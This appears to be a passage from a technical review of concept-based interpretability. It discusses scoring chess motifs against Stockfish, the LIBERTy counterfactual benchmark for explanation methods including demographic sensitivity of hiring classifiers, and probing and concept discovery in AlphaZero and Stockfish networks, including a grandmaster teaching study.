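| At least 75% agreement | 133 | 66.9% | 68.4% |
| Unanimous | 71 | 74.6% | 77.5% |

This is modest evidence. Across all the questions, both confidence intervals just include 50% (48.5% to 70.9% for BinProp and 49.8% to 71.5% for the higher score). Two masters who judged the same question agreed only 63% of the time. Some of the rise in the lower rows comes from counting only questions on which the players agreed. If each player independently preferred BinProp with a probability of 60%, two players who agreed would have chosen BinProp 69% of the time (0.36/0.52), and three who agreed would have chosen it 77% of the time.

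More persuasively, players' preference for the higher-scoring explanation grew with the difference in score. On questions with at least 75% agreement, players chose that explanation 63.7% of the time when the scores differed by at least 0.25, and 76.9% when they differed by at least 0.75. Thirteen of the fifteen players chose the higher-scoring explanation more often than the other.

The players judged whether sentences were plausible, whereas the score applies to the code and not to the wording. To produce the sentences, a script records which facts made the program return True and puts them into a template, and GPT-5.6-Sol then rewrites the text. In a game between Carlsen and Arjun Erigaisi, for example, the facts include that White's bishop on d3 attacks g6 and h7. The script checks the piece locations and material counts in the final text.

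Another test checked whether higher-scoring motifs help a program judge positions. The researchers drew many sets of ten motifs from the four best BinProp runs, with average scores from 0.075 to 0.275. For each set, they fitted a simple formula that predicts Stockfish's evaluation by adding the weights of the motifs that are True. They gave the formula pairs of new continuations, one after the best move and one after a weaker one. Formulas using higher-scoring sets agreed with Stockfish more often about which was better, with a correlation of 0.66.

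This shows that the score isn't due to the particular boards in the test. But it doesn't provide a standard independent of Stockfish, whose evaluations determine which positions count as positives, which weights the formula learns and which continuation counts as better.

### When one motif contains several ideas

*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* lists 192 motifs, many of which combine several conditions, including 19 of Fable 5's 20 and 37 of GPT-5.5's 44. In contrast, 20 of Opus 5's 30 concern a single idea. Fable 5's "Concrete target with safe camp at material parity or better" is True if the player is not behind in material, the player's pieces are safe, and the player has at least one opportunity such as winning material by a capture, besieging a weak pawn, trapping a piece, pushing a passed pawn or attacking the king.

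The "or" in such a motif makes the score hard to interpret. Suppose the motif is True for all eight positives, three because of a weak pawn, three because of an attack on the king and two because of a passed pawn. Its accuracy on the positives is 100%, but none of the three ideas covers more than three of the eight. A reader who sees only the sentence about the weak pawn may credit that idea with the whole score. Scoring each alternative separately would show how often a motif generalises even though none of its ideas does so alone.

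The score may even favour such combinations. In the two best runs, 76% of the motifs use at least two chess concepts, compared with 32% in the two worst. Some of this difference could be harmless, because joining conditions with "and" makes an idea more precise. For example, a passed pawn is worth more when the player is not behind in material.

The library depends partly on the order of the proposals, because the 70% rule checks overlap in only one direction. One proposal, for a particular kind of surplus in pieces, was True for 10,870 winning positions. The evaluator rejected it because the player was ahead in material in all of them. But it covered only 17.7% of the positions with a material lead, so if it had entered the library first, the material motif would have passed the rule and both would have stayed.

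Even a library without duplicates can't show which of two ideas matters when they occur together. Active pieces often occur with a passive opponent, and if both motifs are True for the same positives and False for everything else, they get the same score. Separation has the same limit. One of DeepSeek's accepted motifs is "Bishop blocked by own pawns", which players normally consider a handicap. It is more common in winning positions than losing ones, perhaps because the side ahead tends to have more pawns in the centre.

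### Turning an idea into code

QUEEN's claim that a queen stood on a "useful" diagonal could not be tested because nobody had defined "useful". Here the ideas are defined in code, so anyone can run the function on a new position and get the same answer. The function for passive defence, for example, counts guards of attacked pawns, sole guards of attacked pieces and blockers of passed pawns. The motif is present if the opponent has clearly more of these than the player to move, and the player to move is not behind in material.

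However, the definition is narrower than what players mean by "passive". A player might also call a rook passive if it has no open file, or a knight if it has nowhere to go, but this motif includes neither. Opus 5 covers such a knight with a separate motif about bad minor pieces. A yes-or-no answer also needs a cut-off, so moving one defender can change the answer even though a player would say only that the position had become slightly less cramped. A good score for the function is evidence for the idea as coded, and it supports the sentence only to the extent that the wording matches the code.

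Ideas that are hard to convert into motifs score badly regardless of their merits. Press and Golubev had Fable 5 write plans by the method of Cui and colleagues, then converted the plans into motifs. They scored 0.024, slightly below direct prompting. A plan describes what to do after each reply, which is not a property of a single position, but it may well be more useful to someone who has to find a move. In the puzzles that Cui and colleagues used, o3's average chance of winning was 0.622 without help, 0.611 with a list of the relevant concepts and 0.813 with a written plan based on an engine's lines. A weaker model improved from 0.195 to 0.320 with the concepts, but improved much more with the plan.

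### A pattern in good positions, not the engine's reason

Press and Golubev write that their score measures how well ideas separate favourable positions from unfavourable ones, not whether they reproduce the engine's internal reasoning. The ideas are therefore compared with the truth about the positions, as estimated by Stockfish. Most of the positions are quiet middlegames with small advantages, where no search reaches the end of the game, so the estimate depends on the neural network that evaluates the positions where the search stops.

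If the passive-defence motif scores well for a move, passive pieces distinguish the lines that keep the advantage from those that lose it. But Stockfish may have chosen the move because of an exchange fifteen plies later, in a line where neither side's pieces are passive. If an engine with hand-written rules and an engine with a neural network evaluated the positions alike, each motif would score the same with both.

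## Concept effects in texts made from a known causal model: LIBERTy

Press and Golubev tested their motifs against chess positions. We can also ask how much a concept changes a particular network's output. For example, if a company uses a language model to screen job applications, how much does a candidate's work experience change the model's decision?

Anyone who edits the prompt, as CHIVE does, to change a candidate's experience must decide whether to change the candidate's age and certificates too, since experienced candidates tend to be older and may hold more certificates. Comparing the verdicts on experienced and inexperienced candidates doesn't isolate the effect of experience either, because the model may be responding to their age.

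*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) shows in a small experiment how misleading such correlations can be. Goyal and colleagues trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, using pictures in which 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones green. The network still learned to ignore colour, so recolouring a bar did not change its answer. But TCAV, a method that looks for a concept's direction in the activations, gave colour an importance of 1.0. Goyal and colleagues could expose the error because they drew the bars themselves and could change the colour alone, which nobody can do as cleanly with a concept in a job application.

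### Reviews edited by people

For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid crowdworkers to rewrite each of 2,299 restaurant reviews as if one of four concepts (food, service, ambiance or noise) had been different. The rewrites brought the collection to 15,089 texts. In a simplified example, a review praises the lobster and the decor but complains about a rude waiter. A worker rewrites it to say the lobster was terrible, and the overall rating falls from four stars to two.

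The difference between a network's outputs for the two texts is the reference for judging an explanation. Most of the explanation methods did worse than a simple baseline that finds another real review with the desired food, service, ambiance and noise and uses the network's output for that review.

This reference is weak because an edited review is a worker's guess at what the diner would have written. A diner who hated the lobster might also have been harsher about the waiter. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) got the best results on CEBaB by having a language model rewrite the reviews. Toker and colleagues suspect that this worked because people and language models edit alike, changing a few words and leaving the rest. The method may therefore have done well because it imitates the crowdworkers well.

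### Carrying a change through the equations

LIBERTy, the benchmark by Toker and colleagues, replaces the worker's guess with a simulation. Its core is a *structural causal model*, a set of equations that compute each concept from the concepts that influence it, plus random noise. In the dataset of job applications, the simulation draws gender, race and age at random and codes them as small whole numbers. It then computes

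education = 0.4 × (race + age + gender) + noise,

rounded to a level from 0 (high school) to 3 (doctorate). Further equations give work experience, socioeconomic status, volunteering and certificates, and finally the candidate's quality, which is the correct label. US labour statistics loosely inspired these links, but the researchers do not claim that they are true of the world.

GPT-4o then writes a personal statement from the concept values, a template and a persona. The template is an outline taken from a real statement, and the persona consists of a job title and a few personal details. GPT-4o runs at temperature zero, a setting meant to make it produce the same text whenever it gets the same input.

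A counterfactual takes three steps:

1. Keep the original candidate's noise values, template and persona.
2. Set one concept to a new value.
3. Recompute every concept that depends on it, and have GPT-4o write a new statement.

Here are the designers' equations for a candidate aged 33 to 44 (age level 1) whose education changes from a bachelor's degree (1) to a doctorate (3). The last number in each equation is an invented value for the candidate's noise.

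| Concept | Equation | With a bachelor's degree | With a doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | 0.5 × age + 0.3 × education + 0.2 | 1.0: 6–10 years | 1.6: 11–25 years |
| Status | 0.45 × education + 0.25 × age + 0.2 | 0.9: medium | 1.8: high |
| Volunteering | 0.2 × education + 0.3 × status − 0.4 | 0.1: no | 0.8: yes |
| Certificates | 0.15 × (education + experience) − 0.3 | 0.0: no | 0.45: no |

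The new statement therefore describes someone with a doctorate, a longer career, a higher status and some volunteer work. Gender, race and age stay the same because education does not influence them.

### Individual and average effects

Let *f*(*x*) be the network's probabilities for each label given text *x*, and let *x*′ be the counterfactual text. The *individual causal concept effect* is

*f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*).

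The *causal concept effect* is the average over the whole population,

E[*f*(*X*) | do(*C* = *c*′)] − E[*f*(*X*) | do(*C* = *c*)],

where "do" means that the experimenter sets concept *C* to a value instead of selecting texts that already have it. Individual effects are the reference for local explanations, and average effects for global ones.

Suppose a network reads one candidate's statement and two counterfactuals, one with more experience and one with a certificate. All the numbers are invented.

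| | Not recommended | Potential hire | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original statement | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| With more experience | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| With a certificate | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| **True effect of experience** | −0.30 | +0.10 | +0.20 |
| **True effect of certificate** | −0.10 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Explanation's estimate for experience | −0.20 | 0.00 | +0.20 |
| Explanation's estimate for certificate | −0.10 | +0.10 | 0.00 |

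The *error distance* is the mean of three measures of the difference between the true and estimated effects. For experience, the cosine distance, which compares only the effects' directions, is 0.06. The Euclidean distance is 0.14, and the difference in length is 0.09. The error distance is therefore about 0.10, where 0 would be perfect.

*Order-faithfulness* measures whether the explanation ranks the two changes correctly. The true effect of experience minus that of the certificate is (−0.20, +0.05, +0.15). The difference between the explanation's estimates of these effects is (−0.10, −0.10, +0.20). The signs agree for two of the three labels, so the score is 0.67. Random signs would average 0.5. The measure builds on a condition from Gat and colleagues, who regard correct ranking as necessary for faithfulness. It also applies to methods whose scores are not in units of probability.

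If more experience changes a second candidate's probabilities by (−0.10, −0.10, +0.20), the average effect over the two candidates is (−0.20, 0.00, +0.20), exactly the explanation's estimate. The estimate is then correct as a global explanation of these two candidates but still wrong about the first.

### How the explanation methods scored

LIBERTy has two other datasets. In one, patients describe their symptoms in forum posts, and the network must choose between migraine, sinusitis and influenza. In the other, nurses answer questions from a personnel department, and the network must predict whether they experience violence at work. Together, the three datasets contain 3,247 pairs of texts, which average more than 300 words per text.

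Toker and colleagues explained five networks. They trained DeBERTa-v3, T5 and a small Qwen-2.5 on texts from the simulation, and used Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o without further training. None of these networks is recent. T5 dates from about 2020, and Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o date from 2024.

The explanation methods belong to four families. *Counterfactual generation* uses Gemini-1.5-Pro to edit the text. *Matching* searches 500 other texts for the three most similar ones with the desired concept value, and averages the network's outputs for them. *Concept erasure* removes a concept from the activations. *Concept attribution*, here a combination of ConceptSHAP and TCAV, credits each concept with a share of the network's performance, so it provides only global explanations. These are the average scores for local explanations.

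| Method | How it estimates the effect | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT Match | Texts with similar activations in a DeBERTa trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| ConVecs | Texts with similar predicted concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Approx | Texts with the same predicted concepts, allowing one exception | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| ST Match | Texts that a general-purpose sentence model finds similar | 0.49 | 0.65 |
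| PT Match | Texts with similar activations in an untrained-for-the-task DeBERTa | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Counterfactual generation | An edited version of the text | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| LEACE | Erasure of the concept (disease data only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

FT Match came first but got about a quarter of the comparisons wrong. Its lead comes partly from its design, because it finds similar texts with a trained DeBERTa, and one of the five networks is a trained DeBERTa. On that network, FT Match had an order-faithfulness of 0.88, compared with 0.78 for ConVecs. On GPT-4o, the scores were closer, at 0.70 and 0.68. On Llama-3.1, FT Match scored between 0.52 and 0.66, not far above guessing.

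For global explanations, the researchers ranked the concepts by average effect and compared the rankings. FT Match again had the highest average on each dataset (0.78 to 0.88), while concept attribution scored 0.33 to 0.45, worse than a random ranking. But other methods beat FT Match in some cases. For GPT-4o on job applications, FT Match ordered 18 of the 28 pairs of concepts correctly, fewer than any other method tested in that case, while three others ordered 22 correctly.

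The poor result for edited texts reverses the one on CEBaB. Gat and colleagues had proved that approximate counterfactuals always give order-faithful explanations if they produce the right prediction on average, which Gemini's edits evidently did not. The choice of prompt is not the main reason. The researchers used a prompt that names the concepts to hold fixed and the ones that may change as a result, and they describe it as the best of four. In their own results another prompt did better, with an order-faithfulness of 0.58 against 0.54 on the three trained networks, but this is still well below the 0.79 that FT Match averaged on the same networks and data.

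A more likely reason is that Gemini had no access to the simulation. In the example above, giving the candidate a doctorate also makes them volunteer, which no editor could infer from the original statement. Matching has an easier task because the texts it retrieves come from the same simulation as the reference and were also written by GPT-4o. The checkmate masks favoured methods that remove pieces, and CEBaB and LIBERTy also each seem to favour methods that resemble their own construction. Matching may well be the better method, but the reversal between the two benchmarks is weak evidence for it.

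### Sensitivity to race, gender and age

The counterfactuals also show how strongly each network responds to a concept. For each pair, Toker and colleagues add up the absolute changes in the probabilities of all the labels, then average these sums over the pairs. The maximum is 2. These are some results for job applications. The last row gives the concept's effect on the correct label, according to the equations.

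| | Race | Gender | Age | Education | Experience | Certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 1.30 | 0.29 | 0.73 |
| T5 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 1.14 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.43 |
| Llama-3.1 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| Correct label | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.91 | 1.36 | 0.87 | 0.60 |

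The last row describes the task, and the other rows describe the networks. LIBERTy grades explanations against the network rows. Experience should matter a good deal in the task (0.87), but it has little effect on DeBERTa (0.29), so a sensible-sounding explanation that cites experience as a major reason for DeBERTa's decisions would be wrong.

GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 respond less to race, gender and age than the trained networks do, even though GPT-4o's prompt asked it to take demographic information into account. The researchers think developers probably trained this sensitivity out of both models. But GPT-4o also responds weakly to certificates, a response no developer would have tried to suppress, and neither model had been trained on labels from these equations. In the data on workplace violence, Llama's sensitivity is between 0.21 and 0.23 for all seven concepts, so its low sensitivity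 isn't specific to demographic concepts. GPT-4o's sensitivity to race there is 0.72, higher than that of any trained network and higher than the effect on the correct label (0.48).

These figures also don't measure discrimination. In the equations for job applications, gender influences quality only through education, and switching the gender changes the education level of roughly 40% of candidates. A network that ignored gender but rated candidates with degrees higher would therefore still have a gender effect above zero. The score also adds up absolute changes, so it doesn't show whether men or women benefit.

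Low sensitivity in one test may not carry over to another. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found little bias in GPT-4o and other models when the hiring prompt was simple and warned against discrimination. When they added details such as a company's name and culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10%, interview rates differed by up to 12% in favour of Black and female candidates. Results may also differ for newer models. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested fourteen models from GPT-3.5 to the current generation on pairs of résumés and found that the direction of racial bias had reversed between the older and newer models.

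### Exact within one causal graph

When the noise and the text generator are held fixed, the reference effect matches its definition exactly, with no error from sampling or human judgement. But it depends on the designers' *causal graph*, the diagram of which concept influences which. If they had left out the link from education to experience, the candidate with the doctorate would have kept 6 to 10 years of experience, and GPT-4o would have written a different statement. The same network would then probably have given different probabilities, which would have changed the measured effect of education.

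LIBERTy measures the *total* effect, which includes everything that follows from the doctorate. A rejected candidate may instead want to know the *direct* effect, which is how the verdict would change if the application mentioned a doctorate and were otherwise the same. Gemini's edit could answer that question well and still score badly.

Toker and colleagues reply that the graph need not match the real world, because faithfulness concerns the network, and any precisely known change to the input can test whether a method predicts the network's response. This argument defends the measurements convincingly, but the ranking of methods less so, since a different graph or text generator might suit other methods.

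The effect also includes whatever else GPT-4o changes when it writes a new text. In a published example, the only concept that changes is a marketing specialist's socioeconomic background, from low to medium, but the new statement adds a mention of opportunities to lead teams. A network that rates leadership favorably would respond to that mention, and the benchmark would record the response as an effect of socioeconomic status. Edited texts have a similar problem. In *RATE* (2024), a language model changed one attribute of a text and then changed it back, but another model's scores for the texts did not return to their original distribution.

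Some texts barely express a concept they are meant to include. Human annotators could find or infer all the concept values in the disease texts they checked, but only 84.7% of those in the job applications. For example, if a statement never mentions a certificate, the difference between its two versions has little to do with certificates.

### Concepts that nobody listed

An explanation could score perfectly on LIBERTy and still omit the most important influence on a decision, because the benchmark only tests concepts that its designers chose. For example, the job title and the personal anecdotes in the persona stay the same in every pair, so the scores don't measure their effect.

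In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had a language model read 30 inputs and propose concepts that might affect a decision, instead of using a fixed list. For each concept, they produced pairs of inputs that differed in it, then tested whether another model's decisions changed and whether that model gave the concept as a reason. In hiring, QwQ-32B accepted candidates with better Spanish 4 percentage points more often and seldom cited this. LIBERTy's fixed list would miss this effect because it doesn't include language ability. The search can still miss concepts that the first model doesn't propose.

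In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026) have the model being explained propose the concepts. For LIBERTy's disease texts, three models proposed much the same symptoms as the designers had chosen. This agreement offers limited reassurance because GPT-4o had written the texts to describe exactly those symptoms. For film reviews and Reddit answers, which nobody had generated from a list of concepts, the three models proposed different concepts.

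Even for a listed concept, a measured effect does not show what the network computed. A network might respond to a doctorate because it represents the level of education, or because GPT-4o writes more formally about people with doctorates and the network responds to that formality. Both would change the output in the same way, so telling them apart would require examining the activations.

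## Concepts found inside AlphaZero and Stockfish

Researchers can use probes to look for concepts in a network's activations. Chess suits this method well because programmers have written code that measures concepts such as mobility and king safety in any position, so labelled examples are easy to produce.

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov et al., 2021) looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. AlphaZero had trained only on its own games, so it could not have copied these concepts from human games.

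### Training and scoring a probe

Stockfish 8 has a hand-written evaluation function that adds up separate scores for material, mobility, king safety, threats and so on. McGrath and colleagues treated each score as a concept and wrote 116 more, including forks, pins and details of pawn structure. They computed the concepts for positions from human games, generally using about 100,000 positions to train each probe and 30,000 to test it.

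For each position, a layer of AlphaZero's network computes a list *z* of 16,384 numbers. The probe's prediction of the concept is

*g*(*z*) = *w* · *z* + *b*.

Training finds the weights *w* and the constant *b* that minimise the average squared error plus a penalty, λ(Σ|*w*ᵢ| + |*b*|). The penalty pushes most of the weights to zero, which keeps the probe simple and limits its ability to compute the concept itself.

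The score on new positions is

*r*² = 1 − Σ(*c* − *g*)² / Σ(*c* − *c̄*)²,

where *c* is the true value of the concept and *c̄* its average. If the true mobility scores of three positions are −1, 0 and 1 and the probe predicts −0.5, 0 and 0.5, then *r*² is 1 − 0.5/2, or 0.75. For yes-or-no concepts, the score is twice the accuracy minus 1, so guessing gets 0 and perfect prediction gets 1.

McGrath and colleagues trained a separate probe for each concept, layer and saved version of the network, with the versions spanning a million training steps. The score for Stockfish's total evaluation stayed very low for the first 16,000 steps, but by 64,000 steps it was above 0.75 from the tenth layer on. Probes on later layers were better at predicting whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move, which suggests that the network calculates at least one move ahead. The score for threats in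 general peaked in an early layer and then fell. Later layers may have used that information and dropped it, or stored it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

These results seem to hold for more than one network. *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* repeated the procedure with eight concepts on open-source Leela networks of nearly the same design and found very similar patterns.

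The board already determines the value of every concept, so the network's layers can't add information about it. A probe's score therefore measures how easy a concept is to extract. McGrath and colleagues compare this to an encrypted photograph, which contains the same information as the original but is much harder to interpret. For this reason, they also trained probes directly on the network's input. If a probe does as well on the input as on a later layer, the network's computation has not made the concept easier to extract.

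As another control, they gave every position a random number and trained probes to predict it. No model can predict random numbers for new positions, so this control mostly checks that the procedure is sound. The earliest versions of the network are a stricter comparison, since their weights are still nearly random.

### When the label is at fault

A low probe score might mean that the network lacks the concept, or that the label defines it poorly. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where their probe for Stockfish's total evaluation had the largest errors. In 12 of them, the probe's prediction favoured White more than Stockfish's score did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore a capture in progress because Stockfish's search continues until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's search may stop partway through the exchange, so its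 network has to account for the capture. The probe had therefore learned something slightly different from its label, and arguably more useful.

King safety in Stockfish's neural network may be a similar case. Pálsson and Björnsson compared the network with the hand-written evaluation that Stockfish still included at the time. A weighted sum of the hand-written concepts accounted for only about half of the variation in the network's evaluations. King safety contributed less than a quarter as much to the network's evaluations as to the hand-written ones, and it had one of the lowest probe scores. But in two positions where the hand-written rules rated the attacker as better because of king safety, the network correctly rated the defender as better. The network may measure king safety better than the hand-written label does.

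### Reading a concept and using it

A high score is ambiguous too, because the network may not use what the probe finds, as with the probes on Leela. McGrath and colleagues also acknowledge that the probe may have found something that merely correlates with the concept.

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the paper, studied games between successive versions of AlphaZero before seeing the other results. He thought that the version at 16,000 training steps had only a crude understanding of material, and that the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was in king safety. When the researchers used concepts to predict the network's estimate of who would win, material began to matter at 16,000 steps and king safety at 32,000 or later. These results agree reasonably well with Kramnik's assessment, but a concept can help predict an output without helping to cause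 it.

Pálsson and Björnsson tested whether Stockfish's network uses the concepts that can be read from it. They trained one network normally and six others with a different concept hidden from each. To hide the bishop pair, for example, their program skipped every training position in which only one player had two bishops and used other positions instead. Each of the six then played 9,000 games against the normal one, and the drop in its rating measured the importance of the hidden concept.

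| Hidden concept | Score against the normal network | Rating points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Only one player has a queen | 45.5% | 31.6 |
| Only one player has a bishop pair | 46.9% | 21.7 |
| Only one player has a rook pair | 48.3% | 11.7 |
| Only one player has a knight pair | 48.6% | 10.0 |
| Each player has one bishop, on opposite colours | 49.0% | 6.7 |
| Five pawns stand on dark squares | 49.7% | 1.8 |

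The margins of error are between 3 and 4 points. The researchers invented the last concept expecting it not to matter, and its loss is indistinguishable from zero.

They then trained three kinds of probe for each concept and calculated how strongly the results correlated with the rating losses. The table shows the correlations for the probe's accuracy on the normal network, the fall in accuracy when the concept was hidden, and the gain in accuracy over an untrained network.

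| Probe | Accuracy | Fall when hidden | Gain over untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Decision trees | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Small neural network | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.72 |

Pálsson and Björnsson call the link between probe accuracy and importance only moderate. The bishop pair and the knight pair had almost the same probe accuracy, but hiding the bishop pair lowered the rating by twice as many points. With only six concepts, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.73 runs from −0.20 to 0.97, so even "moderate" is uncertain. When the researchers predicted each concept's rating loss from the results for the other five, using the best probe's accuracy helped very little. Those predictions were wrong by 8.8 points on average, while guessing the average of the other five losses would have been wrong by 10.2 points.

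The fall in accuracy predicted the losses much better, with an average error of 3.7 points. But both come from the same retrained network, so any other effect of the hiding on that network could affect both. Anyone who has retrained the network can also measure the loss directly by playing the games.

The probe detected the less important concepts almost as well in a network trained without any examples of them as in one trained with them. A good probe score therefore doesn't show that the network learned the concept from examples.

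The rating loss is an imperfect measure of the network's use of the bishop pair. Hiding the bishop pair deprives the network of practice with a whole class of positions, and Pálsson and Björnsson acknowledge that this may remove other useful concepts too. The missing concept does seem to explain part of the loss, because the network that never saw a bishop-pair advantage also valued the second bishop less. But the loss is an average over thousands of games, so it doesn't show whether the network used the bishop pair to evaluate any particular position.

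Probes can also miss a concept that is certainly present. Pálsson and Björnsson trained a network to compress a chess position into 32 numbers and then reconstruct the position from them. The reconstruction was almost perfect, so the 32 numbers must encode whether White has a queen. Yet as training continued, a linear probe got worse at detecting the queen, while a small neural network used as a probe improved along with the reconstruction. This favours more powerful probes, but a sufficiently powerful probe could compute the concept itself, and its score would then be weak evidence about the network.

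### Finding directions without labels

All these tests need a person to define the concept first. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people might not have yet. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that someone can pass on to another player or program to help it solve a task. They assume that a concept corresponds to a *direction* in a layer's activations. A direction is a list of weights, like a probe's.

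Instead of labels, they use AlphaZero's search. They take the line that the search preferred and a line that it rejected, meaning one with a lower value or fewer visits. Let *z*ₜ⁺ be the activation after *t* plies of the preferred line and *z*ₜ⁻ the activation after *t* plies of the rejected one. They look for a direction *v* with

*v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ for every *t* up to the end of the line.

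Among the directions that satisfy this condition, the researchers choose the one with the smallest Σ|*v*ᵢ|, which favours directions that involve few activations. Taken literally, the condition allows *v* to be zero everywhere, so a working version needs a minimum gap between the two sides. For plans meant to avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reverse the inequality. They leave out pairs of lines with nearly the same value, because AlphaZero's choice between them may have been arbitrary. They also compare the preferred line with rejected branches that start a few moves later, which leaves fewer directions that fit.

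They first tried the method on concepts that already had labels. On new examples, the inequality held 99% of the time for the presence of particular pieces, 92% for strategic themes and 76% for Stockfish's concepts. A random direction would satisfy it about half the time.

They also tested whether these directions affect AlphaZero's moves by replacing an activation *z* with

(1 − α)*z* + αβ(‖*z*‖ / ‖*v*‖)*v*,

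where α and β control the size of the change and ‖*z*‖ is the length of *z*. In puzzles about a strategic theme, adding the theme's direction could make AlphaZero's network choose a correct move more often. The change is an odd one, because with their best setting, β = 0.01, the added part is at most 1% as long as the original activation, while the formula also shrinks the original by a fraction α. Shrinking alone might affect the moves. But directions that had done better on new examples also produced larger gains, and shrinking would not explain that.

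### Teachable and novel

The search for new concepts started from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher, so the disagreements probably involve something AlphaZero learned late in training. The method produced many candidate directions, which the researchers filtered in two ways.

They kept a concept only if another network could learn it. For each candidate, they collected *prototypes*, positions in which the direction separates AlphaZero's preferred line from a rejected one. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained it on some of the prototypes to imitate the final version's move probabilities, then counted how often the two networks chose the same move on the rest. A student trained on random positions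 from AlphaZero's games improved much less on the concept's positions, so the prototypes seem to share something that a network can learn. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

They also wanted concepts that human games lack. They recorded the network's activations for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. In one late layer, the activations for AlphaZero's positions spanned 8,269 independent directions, and those for human positions spanned 7,857. A candidate passed if, for every number of directions they used, directions from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it more accurately than the same number from human games. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, leaving fewer than 2% of the original set.

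The novelty filter compares samples of games, which only partly reflect what AlphaZero and people know. It would count an idea as new if grandmasters understood it but seldom played it because it was too risky or tiring.

### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the surviving concepts to four of the world's best players: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. The players first solved the puzzles unaided, then saw the same puzzles with the lines AlphaZero had calculated, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts.

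A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The paper gives percentages without names, and these correspond to the following counts.

| Grandmaster | Before study | After study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

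All four players improved, although one did so by only one puzzle. If every answer were independent, chance would produce an overall difference this large only a few per cent of the time. A bigger concern is that the puzzles after the study were different from the ones before, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that their difficulty may have varied. Giving half the players the two sets in the opposite order would have controlled for this.

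The grandmaster study also had no control group. Every grandmaster studied concept puzzles, whereas the network experiment included a student trained on random positions. The grandmasters may have learned something general about AlphaZero's style, for example that it gives more weight to space and active pieces than to material, or that the obvious move was unlikely to be the answer. The network experiment gives some reason to suspect this, because students trained on a concept's prototypes also improved on random positions. A group of grandmasters who studied other AlphaZero positions would have shown how much of the gain was specific to the concepts.

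In one of the puzzles, White can develop a bishop to e3. The grandmaster chose this natural move, but AlphaZero plays the bishop to g5. If Black attacks it with a pawn on h6, the bishop retreats to e3. The detour matters in one line where White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. White is better in that line because the pawn move has exposed Black's king, and would be lost if the pawn were not on h6. The grandmaster called the idea "clever". This player solved none of the concept's four puzzles before the study and two of the four new ones afterwards.

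Another concept involves playing for space when behind in material. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle on this concept before the study but missed its move in another afterwards. Schut and colleagues also report that, after the study, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose a different one. Counting only matching moves may therefore understate what the players learned.

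### Why no move or search tree settles the matter

Suppose AlphaZero plays its bishop to g5, and its search tree shows that, by AlphaZero's own calculation, the move leads to a better position than the alternatives. To explain the move with a concept, we must also say what the good lines have in common, and several answers usually fit.

This invented layer has only three numbers, each measuring something that players can name. The table shows a preferred line and a rejected line after one ply and after two.

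| Line | Own pieces' activity | Opponent's passivity | Own king's safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred, one ply | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Rejected, one ply | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Preferred, two plies | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Rejected, two plies | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Suppose a direction has to score the preferred line at least 1 higher at each ply. Three directions that do this are (1, 0, 0), which means "make your pieces active"; (0, 1, 0), which means "make your opponent passive"; and (0.5, 0, −0.5), which means "become more active at the expense of your king". All three have a total weight of 1, the smallest possible here, so preferring small weights doesn't help choose between them. AlphaZero's search tree doesn't help either, because it contains the same lines with the same values in every case.

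More examples would rule out some of these directions, but a real layer has 16,384 numbers, which leaves room for many more candidates. Schut and colleagues cite a finding by Ramaswamy and colleagues that probing for concepts with different sets of examples can lead to inconsistent conclusions.

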